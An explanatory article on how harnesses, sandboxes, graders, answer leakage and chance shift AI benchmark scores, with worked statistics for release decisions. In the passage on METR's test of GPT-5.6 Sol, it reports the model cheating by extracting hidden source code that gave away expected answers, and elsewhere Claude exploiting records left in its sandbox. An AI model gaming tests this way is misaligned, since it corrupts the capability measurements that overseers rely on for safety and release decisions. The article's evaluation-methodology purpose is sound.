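# How test conditions change AI benchmark scores and what this means for release decisions

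## What moves a benchmark score besides the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called tasks, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right. Benchmarks shaped AI research long before there were chatbots. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and how this result contributed to years of scarce funding. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning.

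Scores now also inform more ordinary decisions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about its draft guidance, mentions purchasing among the decisions that good testing can inform. It lists companies that deploy AI systems, developers and outside evaluators as the organisations that run such tests.

A benchmark score depends on the model, the test conditions and chance. Strictly speaking, the model is its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The test conditions are the tasks, the software and machines that run the test, the grading and the model's access to the answers. Two competent teams can test identical weights on a benchmark of the same name and report scores many points apart. Readers still tend to attribute the whole score to the model.

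### How a score comes about

GPQA-Diamond, one of the simpler benchmarks, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The evaluator's software puts each question and its options into a prompt template and sends the result to the model through the serving stack, which is the software, hardware, numerical precision and provider used to run the model. The model writes some reasoning and picks a letter. A grader, here a text-matching rule, searches the reply for the letter and compares it with the stored answer. A match counts as one and anything else as zero, and the score is the average over the 198 questions.

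Even this test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four public implementations of it. Two of the four prompt the model to think step by step. Their default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, ranges from 0 to 1. Grading also affects the score, since a matching rule written for one answer format can miss a correct letter given in another. And if the provider cuts off a reply before the model gives its answer, the model gets no credit for that question.

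A coding test has more parts because the model works as an agent. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, often dozens of times. An attempt at a task goes roughly like this.

1. The evaluator starts a sandbox, an isolated computer with set limits on memory, processor and network, and loads a software project with a known bug.
2. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, gives the model a description of the bug and a set of tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.
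3. The model asks for an action, the harness carries it out in the sandbox and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model declares itself finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The harness also decides how much of the earlier work stays in the model's view.
4. The grader takes the edited code and runs a suite of tests that the model has not seen.

The usual summary of many such attempts is pass@1, the probability that the model solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over tasks. Other summaries of the same attempts can give very different numbers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its scoring rule. The same guide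 also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

SWE-bench is the best-known coding benchmark of this kind. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue, touched the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its solution counts only if it passes two groups of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests check that nothing else broke. The original programmer's fix is the reference solution, or gold patch. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 4.8%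 of the tasks when given the files that needed editing.

Some of those tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. A hidden test might require the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the remainder, and for about a year and a half model announcements routinely included scores on it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop reporting those scores, because many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests and because every leading model it examined had seen at least some of the tasks or fixes in training. Evaluators also differ in how many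 of the 500 tasks they run. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed", uses the 484 that work on its own machines, and OpenAI once reported results on 477.

SWE-bench Pro is a separate benchmark with the same design. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to provide longer tasks that models were less likely to have seen. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were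 broken. OpenAI therefore no longer recommends either benchmark, though much of what researchers know about test conditions comes from experiments on these tasks.

### Chance and systematic shifts

Running the same test twice usually gives two different scores, mainly because models choose their words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation, because other sources of randomness remain, such as the way a provider batches requests together, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about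 as much when nothing in the setup changed, so the results do not show that any one prompt was better.

Prediction noise is the variation that arises when the same model answers the same task differently each time, and it averages out over repeated runs. Scores also vary with the choice of tasks, since a benchmark contains just one of many equally suitable selections. This data noise shrinks only with more tasks, however often the evaluator repeats the run.

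A systematic shift moves the score in the same direction on every run, so averaging more runs doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Anthropic kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and changed only how much memory and processing power the sandbox allowed. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

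The same disturbance can cause random or systematic error, depending on how the evaluator repeats the test. Anthropic noticed, but did not carefully measure, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service that delivers the model's answers slows down under heavy traffic. This variation is noise if a team spreads its runs over a week, but it biases the comparison if the team always tests the old model at night and the new one at noon.

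### Three sources of systematic shift

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 coding tasks, a score of 60%, and nobody touches its weights from then on. (All figures for this model are invented.)

A benchmark score can change because the tasks become harder or easier. Suppose a benchmark's maintainers remove 40 of its 200 tasks because their hidden tests were impossible to pass from the description alone. A model that failed all 40 and passed 120 of the others would rise from 60% to 75%. GPT-4o similarly rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same harness, although part of that rise may come from a larger share of easy tasks. A stricter grader also makes the same question harder to pass. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".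 The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the grading and the task descriptions and switched to a less restrictive harness. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

A score can also rise because the answers become available during the test. The evaluator reruns the original 200 tasks with internet access. For 18 of the 80 tasks that the model used to fail, the official fix is in the project's public history, and the agent finds and copies it. This raises the score from 60% to 69%. This is runtime leakage, and it can happen without the web. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an advantage by reading records that earlier attempts had left in the sandbox. Contamination is exposure to the tasks or answers during training, so its effect is already in the weights when testing begins. It appears as a difference in scores between sets of tasks. If the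 same invented model solved only 50% of new, unpublished tasks of equal difficulty, compared with 60% of the original tasks without internet access, contamination would be one explanation for the gap. OpenAI compares it to students seeing an exam beforehand, who will do better than students who have not seen it, even if they have not memorised the answers.

The third source is the running conditions (the harness, the sandbox and the serving stack). To save money, the evaluator moves the original test to machines with half the memory. On 12 of the 120 tasks the model used to solve, the sandbox now runs out of memory and shuts down before the agent finishes. The score falls to 108 out of 200, or 54%. In practice, the harness often matters more than the machine. Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by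 up to 15%.

The invented model has now scored 54%, 60%, 69% and 75%. A change in test conditions often moves some models' scores more than others, which can change their rankings. The problem would be fairly mild if every score moved by the same amount. The two models Epoch AI tested responded differently to a change of harness, and the group reports that harnesses have an especially large effect on weaker models.

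### Decisions that rest on scores

Before launching a new version of a model, a developer usually asks whether it is better than the old one and whether anything got worse. To catch declines, many teams keep a regression suite, a set of tasks that the old version passes nearly every time, so that any drop stands out. A change in test conditions can invalidate both comparisons. If the new version runs in an improved harness, the harness can hide a real decline until users discover it. If it runs under worse conditions, the developer may hold back a better model, or its engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault that was in the sandbox. OpenAI adds that flawed scores also distort research priorities over time.

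Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help, because their safety policies require stronger precautions above certain thresholds. In these tests, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error, because it looks like good news and the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. A score that is too high wastes money, causes delay and may keep a useful model from the public. These errors can be large. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, depending on the harness. A developer with only the weakest harness would have concluded that the model could hardly fix software, and outsiders with a better harness would soon have shown that it could do much more. Such tests therefore need serious elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's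 best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget.

Effort alone does not guarantee a reliable score, as a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June 2026. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded none of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities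 and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgement seems reasonable, though its basis is much weaker than a direct measurement would have been.

A misleading score can lead customers to pay for a model that does their work worse, or to rebuild their product around a new model for no gain. It can also hide an improvement. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single reply, while the model's gains were in longer, more complex work. Qodo saw the difference after it built an agent test. Anthropic sells the model, so its account is not neutral evidence, but the explanation is plausible. Customers who rely on published scores also cannot tell whether a two-point lead comes from a better model or from a machine with more memory unless the publisher documents the setup.

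## Deciding which system the score should describe

The evaluator's choice of harness determines what the score describes. The evaluator can run every model in one common harness, run each model in the harness its developer built, or copy the setup that users will get.

Using one harness for every model shows which model does better when the software around it stays the same. This works well for leaderboards and long-term tracking, and Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models. But one harness may suit some models better than others, and all of them may score well below what they achieve in real use.

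A developer's own harness shows how much a model can do with the tools and memory features designed for it. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding the limits of what models can do, which makes such harnesses the natural choice for dangerous-capability tests. But when each model runs in its own developer's harness, a comparison between two developers measures their software as well as their models. An evaluator who adapts the harness to each model can also keep adjusting it until the score goes up, and some of that gain will hold only on the benchmark.

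Testing in the users' setup shows what will change for them if the model changes. This setup often differs from the other two, because a company that builds a model into its product adds its own prompts, tools and limits. Even a developer's published scores may not describe its own product exactly. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* notes that test runs can give slightly different output from ChatGPT, which has a different system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and different tools. A score from the users' setup is the most useful one for a decision about the product they use. It is of little use for judging any other product, and it goes out of date when the product's software changes.

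### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

Results from 2026 showed how far these options can diverge on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal.

The score in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, caps the ratio at 1.15 and squares it. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If the model took 100, it gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used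 to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private.

At the launch in March 2026, the foundation gave every model the same five-sentence system prompt and no tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation had already hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and tested those harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could evidently read the grids and send valid moves, but the gains from the harness did not carry over to unfamiliar games.

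By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's staff examined some of Sol's attempts and traced much of its poor performance to how the harness handled the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes.

Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. With retained reasoning, the private text stays in the conversation, and the model can build on it.

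The other change affects long games, whose history can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. The official harness used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Compaction instead replaces a long history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The summary can omit details, but it can still keep a rule that the model discovered in the first few moves.

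With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. The 25-point gain is the combined effect of the two settings. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games may account for some of its apparent lead.

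François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use through the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but found it tolerable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

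The line he drew excludes systems such as Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The published 99% also depends on a retry rule. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, the team reran every game that scored below 80 with the newer Claude Fable 5, and the higher score counted. The 99% is a respectable engineering result on public games, but it doesn't describe either model.

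### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

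| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

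The headline figures are the best run in each harness, 62.7% with Standard and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even the worst adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points, and it cost less. Reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness, but only about three with the adapter. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, though the amount hardly matters with the adapter. The effect of one setting depends on the other (an interaction), so a team can't learn what reasoning effort does in its product by testing it in a different harness.

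Some of the smaller score differences are probably noise. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so the order of the six adapter scores is weak evidence that "high" is better than "max". The dip at "low" effort in the Standard harness is too large to ignore, but one run isn't enough to explain it.

### A common interface or production settings

ARC Prize argues for a common interface because it wants to measure general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can. By that definition, credit for a solved game should go to the model and not to engineers who prepared software for it. The people in ARC Prize's human tests started without instructions and had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to choose what to write down. On this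 view, poor note-taking is a real weakness in a model, and software that stores information for it would hide that weakness. Using the same harness also rules out better memory software as the reason two companies' models get different scores.

OpenAI argues that a shared harness can still be unfair. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Deleting that reasoning after each move tests a model under conditions that it wasn't trained for and that users of those products won't encounter. The deletion can also lower one model's score far more than another's, depending on how much of its thinking each model puts in its visible replies. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already offered. OpenAI's two settings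 contain no knowledge of the games, and other developers can switch them on as easily as OpenAI can.

For someone deploying the model, OpenAI has the better argument. A score with the memory features switched off is a poor predictor of how a product that uses them will perform. It is also a poor basis for a safety decision, since outsiders can get the higher performance from the public API. ARC Prize's argument is stronger for comparing companies' models on equal terms and for tracking progress over several years. OpenAI goes too far when it advises people comparing models to rely on tests with these settings, because the settings are specific to its own API and other companies' equivalents may work differently.

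The two kinds of score do the most harm when they appear side by side without labels. OpenAI's launch post for Astra put its 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote saying that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness. The number was then repeated without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8%. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit, since Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings.

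ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on and to label the harness each time. Later scores show why both are needed. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. The headline column on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so the three models look nearly equal there, with GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by more than 30.

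### Harness and prompt effects on other benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, because a player who forgets what it has learned can hardly make progress. Epoch AI found smaller harness effects on SWE-bench Verified, where the code itself preserves much of the agent's work. The effects there were at most 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI still ranks the harness as the most important choice in setting up an agent test. The choice of API can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the widely copied older format on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with customers.

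Prompts and temperature seem to matter much less on simple question-and-answer tests. The four implementations of GPQA-Diamond that Epoch AI compared differ even in the system prompt: two have none, one describes the model as a helpful assistant, and one varies by model. But across prompts and temperatures, Epoch AI saw only a six-point spread for gpt-oss, which is about 12 of the 198 questions and was not statistically significant. A test this small could easily miss a real difference of two or three points, but the result still suggests that an evaluator with limited time should worry about the harness first. In agent tests, prompts can still have a large effect.

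Published comparison tables often omit the conditions behind each score. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), Marie traced the scores in four launch announcements from one week of September 2026 and found that companies had copied many of their rivals' numbers from leaderboards and from each other. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table lists 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta's lists 50.3% and 46.7%. Both tables rank Opus 5 higher, but a buyer who took its score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would reverse the order. Copying a score is reasonable if the conditions match, but companies often run the new model with the latest harness and the highest effort, then compare it with older scores for its competitors.

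### Choosing a setup for a release decision

Suppose a company's coding assistant runs on model A, and the company is considering a switch to model B. (The figures are invented.) In the same harness, A solves 52% of the tasks and B solves 58%. B's developer reports 71% in its own harness. The company's engineers have spent a year adjusting their product's prompts to A, and in that product A solves 64% and B solves 61%.

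All of these scores can be correct. B seems to be the stronger model under equal conditions, yet an immediate switch would probably leave users slightly worse off. The 71% suggests that the product is limiting B's performance. The engineers find that the product deletes B's reasoning between steps, and when they change the settings to retain it, B solves 69%. They should also test A with these settings, because A might gain as much. If A rises only to 65%, the company has a good reason to switch the model and the settings together. With only the results from the common harness, the company might have released a worse product. It might also have rejected a better model if it had tested only in its existing product.

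The evaluator should choose the setup before seeing any scores, to avoid the temptation to try several and report only the best. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six adapter runs, because OpenAI reports each model's maximum score across effort levels in its launch post. That made little difference, since all six scores were above 96%. In the Standard harness, the same rule would give 62.7%, although the lowest score was 17.5%. But in a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator should try several harnesses and report the results from all of them, because the purpose is to find the model's best performance.

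### Settings to fix and publish

Most published scores omit details needed to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited public reporting for the EvalEval Coalition, a research community that studies AI testing. They grouped 101,955 results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting; 95.6% lacked the maximum output length and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agent benchmarks, every combination lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

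For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The audit may overstate the problem because it draws on databases and leaderboards, so it could count a setting as missing when it appears only in a developer's PDF. In November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reported a lower figure, with at least one item undisclosed for 78% of 134,652 combinations. Both the collection and the list of required items had changed by then, so the fall doesn't show that reporting improved.

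The coalition's current list, in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, covers sampling settings, reasoning budget, output length, harness and version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. An evaluator preparing a release decision needs a somewhat longer record:

- The exact model version and reasoning effort. Effort alone moved Astra's Standard score from 17.5% to 62.7%. The version also needs checking against what customers can buy: TNW reports that OpenAI's launch post for a time showed a GPT-5.6 Sol score from a reasoning level not on sale.
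- The harness, with its version number and preferably its code. A product such as Claude Code changes over time, so its name alone doesn't identify what ran.
- The full system prompt and task prompt. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code and no needless test files. A footnote discloses this, and a rival tested without such a message might have lost points for its absence.
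- The tools and network access. Code execution can turn a reasoning test into a programming test, and web search can expose the answers. ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and declares any exception in its public configuration files.
- The handling of long conversations: whether the harness keeps private reasoning, how much text it allows, and whether it then deletes or summarises. These choices made the 25-point difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.
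- The API and the provider, since the same weights can perform differently depending on who serves them and how.
- The temperature and other sampling settings. Their effect may be small, but nobody can repeat the run exactly without them.
- The maximum output length. Too low a limit cuts off answers, and Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond.
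- The limits on steps, time, money and the sandbox's resources, because a model that runs out of any of them fails for a reason other than ability. The record should come from the actual run, not from the plan. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost more.
- The set of tasks and its version. A public and a semi-private score on ARC-AGI-3 are not interchangeable, and neither are scores on 477 and 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.
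- The number of attempts and the rule for combining them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic averaged 25 trials on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. Both are averages, though the one over 25 is steadier. Keeping the best of several attempts would measure something else.
- The grader's version and the treatment of runs that crash, because counting a crash as a failure lowers the score and rerunning it may not.
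- The source and date of every competitor's score, so that a reader can tell which models ran under the same conditions and which numbers came from somebody else's table.

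## Measuring how much scores vary by chance

Even after a team has fixed and recorded its setup, it needs to know how much scores vary by chance before it attributes a difference to the harness, the sandbox or the model. Otherwise its engineers may spend a week investigating random variation.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one agent configuration beat another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, and a gap of 0.300 on one task accounted for the whole lead. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a margin of error that included zero. Both configurations now scored 0.800 every time on the task with the large gap, so the original lead had come from one unusually bad attempt.

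### Data noise and prediction noise

Much of the current method for handling this problem goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Anthropic's Evan Miller (2024), which applied to AI benchmarks the statistics that other sciences use for experiments. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of possible tasks. The benchmark score estimates how the model would do on the whole collection, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

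Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, builds on this and measures how large the different kinds of noise are in practice. The basis is a standard identity:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose tasks are graded pass or fail, and a model solves task *i* with probability pᵢ. Let p be the average of these probabilities. The data variance is the average of (pᵢ − p)², which is large when the model finds some tasks much easier than others. The prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is large when the model often succeeds on one attempt at a task and fails on the next. The two variances add up to p(1 − p).

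Two hypothetical agents show the extremes. Agent X solves half of all tasks every time and never solves the others. Agent Y has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have an expected score of 50% and a total variance of 0.25, but all of X's variance is data variance and all of Y's is prediction variance. X gets the same score every time the benchmark is rerun, so reruns can't show how it would do on a different set of tasks. The choice of tasks doesn't affect Y's expected score, which can be estimated to any precision by averaging enough reruns.

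### The margin of error on one score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. For a benchmark of N tasks, each attempted once and graded pass or fail, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

Suppose a company uses model A and is considering model B. On a 500-task benchmark, A solves 350 tasks (70%) and B solves 360 (72%), with one attempt per task. These figures and all later ones for A and B are invented. A's standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 74%. B's standard error is 2.01 points.

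The formula is reliable only with a reasonably large number of tasks. A model that solves all 30 tasks in a benchmark gets a standard error of zero, even though a model that fails one task in ten would still have a 4% chance of a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that these error bars are usually much too small with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones. Wang considers the usual formula adequate above about 100 tasks. The disagreement hardly matters at 500 tasks, but Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100, and the more cautious advice seems right there.

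The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but related tasks carry less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found an even larger effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten variants from each of ten templates. As a rough correction, evaluators can multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ measures how similar the results are within a source. On GSM-Symbolic ρ was 0.74,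 so error bars should be 2.8 times as wide with ten variants per template. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, ρ was typically only about 0.04, but taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Evaluators can estimate ρ from earlier models' published results, and Qiu got good predictions for SWE-bench Verified from as few as three models.

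### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The simplest way to compare A and B is to combine their standard errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(2.05² + 2.01²) = 2.87 points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 5.6 points. B would need to lead by at least that much for the evaluator to rule out chance with 95% confidence, but it leads by two points.

This calculation is the right one if the models took different sets of tasks, since B might have had the easier set. When both take the same tasks, it wastes information. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, and a difficult selection lowers both scores together without doing much to the gap between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by computing the difference on each task first:

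SE(A − B) = √(Var(A − B) / N), where Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If each model gets one pass-or-fail attempt per task, the variance of the per-task score difference depends only on the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If A alone solves a share *a* of the tasks and B alone solves a share *b*, that variance is a + b − (a − b)².

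Suppose both models solve 302 of the 500 tasks, A alone solves 48, B alone solves 58, and neither solves the other 92. The variance is 0.096 + 0.116 − 0.0004, or about 0.212. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.06 points and a threshold of 4.0 points. The paired comparison therefore reduces the lead B needs from 5.6 points to 4.0 without any extra runs. B's two-point lead is still well below that threshold. B won 58 of the 106 tasks on which the models disagreed, and 106 flips of a fair coin would produce at least 58 heads fairly often.

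An evaluator who has only the published averages can still estimate this figure. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score alone, so SE(A − B) is roughly equal to SE(A). In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.05 points and again a threshold of 4.0. The rule works because similar models have similar chances of success on each task, mostly near 0% or 100%. It can fail, for example when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. It is therefore better for reading other people's results than for deciding on a release, and an evaluator who has the task-level results should use those instead.

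### Averaging over repeated runs

If each model attempts every task K times, the evaluator can average the results for each task before comparing. This reduces the prediction noise and leaves the data noise alone:

SE(A − B) = √((D + P/K) / N)

Here D is the data variance of the difference between the models and P is its prediction variance.

The gain from averaging depends on whether prediction noise or data noise is larger. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two models trained from the same starting point. Closely related models are especially likely to have difficulty with the same tasks, which helps a developer compare a new version with the old one. On HumanEval, an older benchmark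 of 164 programming tasks, two models scoring near 50% need to differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, or 8 in a paired one, to be distinguishable from chance. Using both pairing and averaging reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Suppose that for A and B, the prediction standard error is twice the data standard error, and that we run each model ten times.

1. The paired standard error for one run each is 2.05 points, and its square is 4.2.
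2. If the prediction error is twice the data error, its square is four times as large. Prediction noise therefore accounts for four fifths of the 4.2, or 3.36, and data noise for the remaining 0.84.
3. Ten runs divide the prediction part by ten, to 0.336. The data part stays at 0.84.
4. The sum is 1.176, and its square root is 1.08 points.
5. Multiplied by 1.96, this gives a threshold of 2.1 points.

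If B still leads by two points after ten runs, the result falls just short of 95% confidence. Even with unlimited runs, B would need a lead of 1.8 points to reach that level because of the data noise.

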